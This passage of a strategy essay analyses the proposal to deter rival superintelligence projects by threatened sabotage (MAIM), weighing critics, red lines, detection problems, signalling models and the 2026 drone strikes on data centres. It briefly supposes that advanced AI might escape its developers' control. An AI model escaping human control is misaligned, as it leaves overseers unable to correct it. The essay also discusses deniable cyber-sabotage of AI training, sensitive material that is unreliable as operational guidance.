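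Kostyuk and Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) used data on cyber and physical attacks in Ukraine and Syria, and found that the cyberattacks had no discernible short-term effect on battlefield behaviour. A RAND study by Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) looked for cases in which states had used cyber operations to coerce, and found that Russia and North Korea were more likely to have done so than China or Iran.

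In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued that cyber operations make several of Schelling's requirements for coercion hard to meet. An attacker that explains what it can do may prompt the target to repair the weakness the attack relies on, but without an explanation the target has to take the threat on trust. They thought cyber power was more promising for wearing an opponent down or obstructing its plans than for signalling, and this fits Stuxnet well.

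Decades of research have found that cyberattacks seldom lead to larger conflicts, and *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* treats this as one of the main findings. The survey experiments by Kreps and Schneider are consistent with it. A secret, reversible or modest attack gives its victim little reason to start a war, but also little reason to give in.

### The threats that leave no strike to study

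All this evidence comes from attacks that were carried out, so it leaves out threats that succeeded without an attack. Slantchev (2014) points out in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, that a threat burdens the state making it only if it fails, since a state whose threat succeeds need not do anything. In October 1962 the United States was ready to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet Union removed the missiles, partly in return for American concessions, so Cuba does not appear in any list of bombing campaigns. If Khrushchev had refused, Cuba might have become another example of a limited strike that failed.

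Two imaginary worlds show how misleading this can be. In each, a state makes 100 threats and strikes every target that refuses to comply.

| | Yield to the threat | Refuse and suffer a strike | Yield after the strike | Success rate of strikes | Success rate of the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 70 | 30 | 3 | 10% | 73% |
| Second world | 10 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 19% |

The failure of Rolling Thunder and the low rate of concessions to cyberattacks do not show that threats of limited force are useless. A researcher who studied only the strikes could get the same answer whether the policy worked well or badly.

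These cases do not show that such threats work, either. When an opponent holds back, a government will be tempted to credit its own threats, though the opponent may never have intended to act. Echevarria quotes Kissinger's observation that deterrence can be tested only "by events that do not take place", and that nobody can demonstrate why something did not happen. Iran did not build a nuclear weapon in the decade after Stuxnet, but it had not built one in the years before, and its leaders said throughout that they did not want one.

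Selection also affects the attacker's side. Governments often choose limited force because they do not care enough about a dispute to use more, or because they fear the consequences, as Johnson did. Some limited strikes may fail because the attacker lacked resolve, and a more determined government might do better with the same amount of force. The record of secret sabotage has a further bias because it includes only the operations that somebody discovered, and one that worked perfectly may always be mistaken for an accident.

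The record of actual strikes is the right one to consult for a leader whose threat has already failed, because the remaining opponents are those who did not believe the threat, did not understand it or cared too much to yield. A limited strike may change the minds of those who thought the attacker was bluffing. But North Vietnam's leaders cared too much to yield, and more bombing could only show them harm they had already decided to endure.

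## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatened sabotage, and its critics

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. In their report, "Superintelligence Strategy", they predicted that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain an overwhelming lead. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and suggested rules to keep it from turning into war.

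### Why a state might attack

That September, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja restated the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), which traces the danger to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. While people do most of the research, a state that is six months behind another can probably tolerate the gap. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month. A six-month lead would then equal five years of ordinary progress at the first speed, or sixty at the second.

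The leading state might then build weapons that its rivals could not match, perhaps including defences that could stop nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise not to use such weapons would reassure Russia, for example. The leading state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that either danger gives a rival a reason to act before the project is finished.

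Several of these steps may be wrong. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the gap between the United States and China may stay small, that China could steal the leading model, and that nuclear forces might survive any attack by a superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But a government can start a war because it mistakenly believes it is in danger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI will give any state such dominance, but they still take seriously the risk that frightened adversaries would attack to prevent it.

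### From espionage to missile strikes

MAIM includes an escalation ladder whose steps range from small, secret measures to large, open ones. The table adds how each step might help stop a project and warn its owner.

| Step | How it could hold the project back | What the rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reveals how far the project has got, and theft of a model would narrow the gap | Usually nothing, unless it catches the spies |
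| Covert sabotage | Slows the work | Little, as long as the failures look accidental |
| Open cyberattack | Disables systems until the owner restores them | The attacker objects and is able to get in |
| Strikes on data centres | Destroy equipment | The attacker will risk a war |
| Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Little direct effect | Continuing may cost more than the project itself |

Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends the escalation ladder to nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure. He considers these much less likely than cyberattacks, but they would be limited nuclear options in the original sense.

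Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed several measures to keep the stand-off stable. Governments would tell one another what they considered dangerous and how they might respond. Companies would build data centres in remote areas, so that an attack on one would kill few civilians. States would develop ways to inspect each other's projects and distinguish dangerous ones from data centres that run consumer services. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a bid to break out.

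Most of these measures would have been familiar to Schlesinger. Communicated escalation ladders serve the same purpose as his escalation boundaries, and remote data centres the same purpose as his order to limit casualties. The last measure differs because it depends on the rival. Schlesinger could protect his withheld force himself, for example by putting it in submarines, but a would-be saboteur can threaten its rival's data centres only as long as the rival leaves them exposed.

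The proposal has conflicting aims for cybersecurity. According to Delaney, a government that wanted MAIM to work might deliberately choose weaker security than it could have, so that rivals could see into its projects and cyberattacks would stay effective enough that nobody needs missiles. But "Superintelligence Strategy" also calls for keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists, and a network that Chinese military hackers can enter is unlikely to keep everyone else out.

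### Stopping a project and warning its owner

Hendrycks and Khoja give sabotage two purposes without clearly separating them. Sabotage can stop a project (denial) or warn its owner that worse will follow (coercion), and only the second use resembles a limited nuclear option.

MAIM's proponents appeal to deterrence by denial when critics ask whether a saboteur could retaliate reliably or whether the victim would know who had attacked. They reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a project as soon as it looked like an imminent threat. They add that it does not depend on attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a state whoever the saboteur is. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A merchant may decide not to build a warehouse in a town where warehouses keep burning down, even if nobody has caught the arsonist.

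Elsewhere they rely on coercion. If a rival races anyway, other states should use "escalating interventions to communicate rising discomfort" and show that they are willing to go further. If all other communication fails, early attacks can "act as a message that a line has been crossed". An anonymous attack conveys this poorly, because the rival needs to know who objects and what would satisfy them.

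The two purposes also call for different attacks. A state trying to stop a project wants surprise and as much damage as possible, while one trying to warn its rival does limited damage, makes sure the rival notices, and waits for an answer. The project's owner could use the wait to improve security, as North Vietnam strengthened its defenses under gradual bombing, so a failed warning may make a later attempt to stop the project harder.

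Delaney's estimates show how much the distinction matters. He splits the case for MAIM into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's probability, if the earlier claims hold |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
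| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But his second claim already includes a six-month delay, so by his own definitions the chance that attacks cause such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent figure is the chance that they also persuade Washington to back down. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that sabotage works as denial but not as coercion.

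Delaney's 60 per cent probability of American acquiescence looks high given how rarely past cyberattacks have won concessions, but he has in mind a China prepared to go much further than most of those attackers. His figures also leave out the case in which the threat alone works and China never has to attack.

### Red lines and compliance

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, agrees that states will take action if a rival tries to build it. But in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he tests the proposal against a list of conditions for successful deterrence and concludes that its main weakness is the red line, the point at which a state would respond.

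Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. A company might use the same systems for ordinary programming one month and for designing their own successors the next. The change would also be gradual, because AI already speeds up human researchers, and does so more with each new model. A state could therefore approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of this self-reinforcing progress.

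Moving the red line earlier creates other difficulties. A model that is better at general programming is usually better at AI research too, so a ban on one would restrict the other. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve it further after its initial training, yet a foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expected the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, but it needs the threat to obtain the inspections that would let it detect that activity. To break the circle, the state might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which he compares to blackmail.

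Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. They expect governments to clarify their limits over time through regular talks.

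Ambiguity works better for deterrence than for compellence. A state can stay well short of a vague limit on attacking another country's power grid by leaving the grid alone, and it gives up little by doing so. An AI developer, however, already moves towards the limit in its normal work. Once the sabotage begins, the developer's government has to know what to shut down and how to prove that it has done so. If it closes one laboratory and the attacks continue, it cannot tell whether it has conceded too little or whether concessions make no difference.

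Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor this more easily, and a government would know what it had to do to comply. But complying would mean giving up many useful applications of AI along with the dangerous ones, and a demand that much larger is harder to enforce with a small attack.

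### Would the threat outweigh the prize?

Even a clear demand must leave the target better off complying than defying it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, questioned whether MAIM does this in their 2025 critique, "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage". In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argued that halting an AI project would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". Since the state loses the project either way, it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

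This is the strongest objection to MAIM as coercion because it applies even when the threat is clear and believable. But a state that stops voluntarily saves the money it would have spent and avoids any fighting, so the objection is not conclusive.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model two states that each choose to race or pause, and allows the costs of a race to exceed the benefits of winning it. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose a state gains 50 by winning, loses 40 if its rival wins safely, and loses 200 in a catastrophe such as loss of control. Each state gets zero if both pause, and each is equally likely to win if both race.

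| Believed chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +25 | −56 | −15.5 |
| 25% | −12.5 | −80 | −46.25 |

At 10 per cent, the states face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. At 25 per cent, each state prefers to pause if it is confident that its rival will pause too. Theorists call this a trust dilemma, and inspections that give states this confidence may be more useful than threats.

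Threats matter more in the first row. Suppose that a state racing alone expects sabotage, and that it would waste 10 units if the sabotage stopped its project. It should then pause only if sabotage has a better than 71 per cent chance of stopping the project, since:

25 × (1 − s) − 10 × s < 0 when s > 0.71

If the saboteur would also inflict a further 40 units of damage elsewhere, the required chance falls to 33 per cent. Abecassis predicted this shift without using numbers. He expects sabotage to delay an AI project without stopping it, so a state that wants to deter a determined rival will have to threaten wider punishment, which increases the danger of escalation. In two tabletop exercises he describes, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued their projects more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is small.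 The result may also simply reflect what the organisers think sabotage can do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if a rival raced at any cost. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less risky methods if other states focused their threats on the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". The first two benefits are real but modest. The third is harder to count as a success, because by then the warnings have failed and the next step may be war.

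### Can rivals see the danger coming?

A state also has to know when to act, and Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it often will not. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both this objection and his reply.

Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them. A breakthrough might also spread through a laboratory faster than intelligence agencies could understand it. At least a dozen American laboratories were working on frontier models, some at several sites. The spying itself could also cause a crisis, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

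Arnold distinguishes two kinds of error. A state may miss a real bid for superintelligence, or it may attack a harmless project, for example by mistaking chips bought for a national cloud-computing service for preparations to build one. If dangerous projects are rare, the second error can be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that spies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine is:

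(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

Two alarms in three would be false. If a warning strike followed a false alarm, the target could not comply, because it would have no project to end, and its denials would look just like defiance.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame this danger on the race to superintelligence and say that MAIM's inspections would reduce it. They are right that governments would fear each other's projects even without MAIM. But a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each mistake more damaging and gives the target more reason to hide.

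MAIM's proponents compare it to American pre-emption against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran still refuses to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites, so the case is poor evidence that threatened sabotage will lead states to open their AI projects to inspection, as the proponents hope.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, and find none of them clearly present in MAIM.

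| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Their verdict on MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | Missing, because AI advances gradually |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Missing, because states may hide projects or misjudge them |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing, because attackers could imitate somebody else |
| Forces able to retaliate will survive | Uncertain |
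| Retaliation will almost certainly succeed | Uncertain, because the owner may rebuild or move the project |
| The weapons are hard to lose control of | Uncertain, because advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Missing so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja call such comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds. They add that MAIM needs to work only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. Their reply answers the objections about surviving forces and reliable retaliation fairly well, but not those about red lines and visibility, since a state that acts first needs to know when to act.

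Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with the easiest nuclear case, an all-out reply to an all-out attack. MAIM and limited nuclear strikes both lack some of the same features of that case. MAIM therefore resembles Schlesinger's doctrine more than it resembles mutual assured destruction, which it is named after, and it has the same problems as Schlesinger's doctrine.

Mazarr goes further in a 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM inverts Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither superpower being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

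*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses a related difference mathematically. Let D be the damage from a failed nuclear first strike, p the chance that the strike succeeds, and I the cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

(I + (1 − p) × D) ÷ p

A state needs a larger prize to justify going ahead when the war would do more damage. With p at 0.9 and I at 10, the prize has to exceed about 122 if the damage, D, is 1,000, and about 567 if D is 5,000. In the paper's model of an AI race, the expected damage has no effect on the decision to go ahead, because the loser can no longer retaliate and a state that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely.

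The result depends on the assumption that the winner dominates completely. If the result is correct, it helps explain MAIM's appeal, because the rival would threaten sabotage while it could still impose a penalty. It also explains the danger, because the rival would have to act before it lost that ability and might not know when that would happen.

### Self-defence or aggression?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur wants to preserve a balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently regard training an AI system as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would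 have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect norms about AI to change as well.

No outside authority is likely to settle who the aggressor is, and the target's opinion matters most in coercion. Jervis saw an advantage in defending the status quo, and each side could claim it. The saboteur would be defending the existing balance of power, and the victim its own territory and a lawful industry, so each might expect the other to give way.

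The RAND authors also doubted that the threat was believable. As Mazarr summarises their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and a state that reached superintelligence first could block the attack altogether. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is much more vulnerable than the RAND authors suggest, because it depends on huge data centres, poorly secured laboratories and fragile supply chains.

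The first part of the RAND objection weakens the case for denial more than the case for coercion. A state may need to hit hundreds of targets to stop its rival, but only a few to send a warning. It must still consider how the rival will respond. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, in which case China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. American planners in 1974 also had to consider how an adversary would respond to a limited strike.

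### Protection and reassurance as alternatives

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and then make such attacks less rewarding by dispersing, hiding and defending the equipment. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Both proposals would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

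Protecting AI projects might not bring stability immediately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats to use missiles. A frightened state would then have to choose between a dangerous attack and doing nothing, much like the president in Schlesinger's account of the old war plans. Mazarr argues that the state would have less to fear, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment of defeat. His strategy is considerably weaker if progress is sudden.

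Patell and Guest focus on the fear that could lead a rival to start a preventive war. The rival would have to believe three things: that AI can give a state overwhelming dominance, that the United States is about to achieve it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Beijing considered each of these 50 per cent likely given the ones before, it would put the chance that all three were true at 12.5 per cent. If American reassurance cut the last figure to 20 per cent, the total would fall to 5 per cent, perhaps enough to make war look like the worse option.

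The power a state could gain from AI is attractive, but it also makes it hard for the state to reassure its rivals. A penalty for breaking a promise might seem large today but trivial to a state that dominated the world, and a government with peaceful intentions might abandon them, or lose office, once it had that power.

### What governments have said

The TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version of the proposal, calls for an official declaration. It says the United States "must make clear" where it stands on rivals' destabilising AI projects. Neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor their main critics cite a government that has adopted or rejected the threat.

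American statements about AI have mostly been about winning. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such public statements give rivals a reason to fear an American lead, and MAIM starts from that fear. But Trump has not threatened to sabotage anyone.

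Chinese views are harder to establish, and much of the English-language debate relies on second-hand accounts. Mazarr says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to build it. If these accounts are right, Beijing may currently have little reason to attack an American project, and might not recognise an American attack on a Chinese project as a warning about superintelligence.

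A Chinese warning aimed at an American company could also reach the wrong audience. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore attack a company to influence Washington, even if Washington did not consider itself responsible for the company's project.

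The most relevant official threat is to retaliate for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which is still current, as warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The review does not specify whether the loss of a frontier AI project would be damaging enough, so a foreign government planning a small, open cyberattack on one would have to guess.

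## Whether limited sabotage of an AI project could carry a signal

There is no public record of a government sabotaging a frontier AI project to make its owner stop. The nearest evidence comes from 2026, when Iran and Ukraine attacked commercial data centres during wars. Those attacks help test whether a saboteur could meet the requirements of a limited strike. The target has to notice the attack, know who carried it out, recognise its limits and believe that the saboteur is holding back a worse one. The target also needs a way to comply that the saboteur can verify, and enough time to decide.

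### Data centres under attack in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fighting the fires (Fortune, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software across the region stopped working. Observers believed that nobody had deliberately aimed air strikes at data centres before.

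At first it was unclear whether Iran had meant to hit Amazon's data centres. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, could not say whether the drones were aimed at Amazon, and Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes them as part of a barrage against several Gulf states. Iran's Fars News Agency then said Iran had hit the Bahrain site on purpose, to learn what part such centres played in American military and intelligence work. The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

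The explanation was plausible because the American military runs some of its computing on AWS. But AWS declined to comment, and outsiders did not know whether the attack had disrupted military work. Iran may have chosen Amazon deliberately or found a reason afterwards. Either way, the reported statements gave a grievance but no terms, so Amazon could not tell what would prevent another attack.

The damage lasted longer than Amazon expected. In April it expected restoring service to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain operation was still effectively offline. Most customers had meanwhile resumed work in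 other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, so the strikes did much less lasting harm to their work than to the buildings. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the Emirates was considering underground sites.

In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes this as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* places the third attack in Vladimir, well inside Russia. Retaliating against the same kind of target sets a simple limit on escalation, much as Iran did in 2025 when it matched its response to the number of bombs the US had dropped.

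*Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) treats the Gulf, Russian and Ukrainian attacks together as a new front in war. The attacks are good evidence about damage and recovery, but not about whether a strike on a data centre would start a war, because in each case the war had already begun.

### How much depends on one site

A small attack frightens the owner of an AI project only if the saboteur could plausibly do far more damage, which depends partly on how concentrated the computing is. Epoch AI, a research group that studies data centres through satellite images and permits, tracks 99 AI sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, 28 per cent of it at the five largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the list covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing in September 2026, when it had 86 sites. The five largest sites therefore hold roughly an eighth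 of the world's capacity, if power is a fair guide to computing.

A single company can be more exposed. On mid-2026 figures and projections from Epoch AI, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would have four large sites to itself by the autumn, and the biggest would provide nearly half of their combined capacity. It also shared two others. The same data show that the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a company's total capacity grew that fast and an attack destroyed a fraction *f* of it, the setback in months would be:

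7 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*))

Losing a tenth of its capacity would set the company back by about one month, losing a quarter by three months, and losing 46 per cent by six. These estimates hold only if construction elsewhere continues at the same pace. A company with nothing else under construction would take longer to recover, since Epoch AI reports that even the fastest large projects take up to two years to go from empty land to operation.

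A trained model is much easier to save than the machines that produced it. It consists of numbers called weights, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An owner who keeps copies in several places will not lose a finished model when one data centre burns down. Developers also save copies of the partly trained model during training, so an interrupted run need not start from scratch.

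A saboteur can therefore threaten a project's future progress and its ability to run models at scale, but can hardly threaten to take away what it has already learned. The threat is much weaker once the model the saboteur fears exists.

### Noticing the attack and identifying the attacker

A drone strike is obvious, but the target of quiet sabotage may mistake it for bad luck. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that training runs are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which gives many cyberattacks cover. They count this as an advantage, because a state could disrupt a dangerous project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". The cover is useful for denial, where the aim is only to hold the project back, but it is a serious defect for coercion, because a company whose new model disappoints will first suspect its own methods, as Stuxnet's makers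 hoped Iranian engineers would.

Ordinary accidents also help hide physical sabotage. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a rise that is probably due in part to the building boom, so individual sites may be no less reliable than before, but investigators still have more accidental fires to rule out. If a country has 20 serious data-centre failures a year by accident and one by sabotage, the chance that any given failure is sabotage is 1 in 21. If accidents double, it falls to 1 in 41. Physical or digital traces of sabotage can raise that chance again, but investigators need time to find them.

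Finding out who was responsible takes more time. After an arson attack on a Starlink satellite station in Poland on 23 September 2026, Turkish police made 85 arrests the following month, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. That is fast for a criminal investigation, but catching the people who lit a fire does not by itself establish whether a government sent them.

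The saboteur can remove the doubt by admitting what it did. A public admission puts the victim's leaders under pressure to retaliate. A private one, made to the rival government with details that only the saboteur could know, would let those leaders respond without being publicly humiliated, though they would have to trust both the saboteur and their own officials not to leak it. Iran's experience suggests that the admission should come at once and include terms, because an explanation given days later may look like an afterthought.

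### What secrecy costs the saboteur

The earlier invented example can show how much deniability weakens the signal. In that example, an irresolute coercer would make an open strike with a probability of only 0.25, so two strikes raised the expected threatened loss from 18 to 52.4, more than the 40 the target would lose by yielding.

Deniable sabotage takes less nerve. Suppose an irresolute state would commit it with probability 0.9 in each round. Even if the target correctly identifies the saboteur both times, its belief that the saboteur is resolute rises only from 0.3 to:

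0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9²) = 0.346

If the withheld force could inflict a loss of 60, the target's expected loss from the threat is then 0.346 × 60 = 20.8. This is about half of what it would lose by yielding, so it carries on. If accidents would have caused a similar failure in half of all rounds, and the target cannot tell sabotage from an accident, the expected loss is only 19.3.

The table compares three kinds of sabotage. The middle row assumes that an irresolute state would make a private admission half the time. The last column gives the highest risk of war that each act could carry without making the whole sequence more dangerous than two open strikes that each carry a 5 per cent risk.

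| Kind of sabotage | Chance that an irresolute state would do it | Expected threatened loss after two acts | Acts needed before the target yields | Highest acceptable risk of war per act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.25 | 52.4 | 2 | 5% |
| Admitted privately | 0.5 | 37.9 | 3 | 3.4% |
| Deniable | 0.9 | 20.8 | 15 | 0.7% |

Secrecy makes retaliation less likely, but a bluffing state would also commit an act that carries little risk. The target learns more from an open attack because it exposes the saboteur to retaliation. A deniable act would be the better choice only if it were about seven times safer than an open one and the saboteur carried it out 15 times.

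Deniability also narrows the range of targets that sabotage could persuade. A target that would lose less than 18 by yielding gives in to the threat alone. Two open strikes change the decision of any target that would lose between 18 and 52.4, while two deniable acts do so only for targets that would lose between 18 and 20.8.

These figures rest on the assumption that only danger would deter a bluffing state from acting. Such a state might also be unwilling to carry out a deniable operation that took years to prepare or used up a rare way into the target's systems. A target that recognised what the operation had required would take it more seriously. But much of this would be invisible from outside, and the saboteur could not prove it without revealing some of its methods.

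Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, ask whether saboteurs would eventually run out of methods as each side improved its defences. Suppose each act of sabotage prompted repairs that cut the damage the saboteur could still inflict by 5 per cent. After two open strikes, the target's expected loss from the threat would still be 47.3, enough to make it yield. After 15 deniable acts, the saboteur could inflict only 27.8, and the target would carry on even if it were certain that the saboteur was resolute.

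### Where the attack stops

Satellite images can show that a physical attack was limited to one building. Hendrycks and his co-authors make the start of physical attacks one of the thresholds on their escalation ladder, and it is the one both sides would find easiest to recognise. The limits of a cyberattack are harder to see. An intruder who can interrupt a training run may also be able to steal the model or return later, so a victim who finds one intrusion has to assume there may be others.

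Shared sites also make it harder to confine an attack to its target. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that one site may run many jobs at once for different users. Three companies use Colossus 2, the largest known site, so sabotage meant as a warning about one company's project could interrupt the work of the other two. Iran said it was attacking support for the American military, but those known to have been affected were bank customers and delivery firms. The proposal for MAIM calls for data centres in remote places, but Colossus 2 is in Memphis, a large city. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) argues that governments need to better understand how such attacks would affect people and the environment nearby.

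The most clearly limited attack would probably be a brief interruption at one site that hurt nobody, destroyed no data and ended when the attacker had said it would. It would show access and restraint. But the attacker would lose little if the victim chose not to retaliate, so a bluffing state might be willing to try it. The features that make an attack look limited can therefore make it less convincing as a signal.

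### What the saboteur could hold in reserve

In the example, a target that values its lead at more than 60 will not yield even if it is certain the saboteur is resolute. Another small attack cannot change that, so the saboteur has to threaten something larger.

| Withheld force | Why the target might believe it | Why it might not work | Danger of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider sabotage | The first act proved that the saboteur had access | The target can repair the weakness | Depends on the damage |
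| Strikes on data centres | The missiles exist and the target cannot repair them away | The saboteur may be afraid to use them | High |
| Sanctions | Governments often impose them and can lift them again | They work slowly | Low |

Wider sabotage is the natural next step after a limited attack, but it may not be frightening enough to work as a threat. *Against racing to AGI* notes that even wars involving states with strong cyber forces have seen few cyberattacks with a severe impact. A state could hold back its best methods for a crisis, as nuclear powers held back most of their weapons. But the target cannot count those methods, and it may reasonably suspect that an attacker who carried out a small attack is incapable of a large one.

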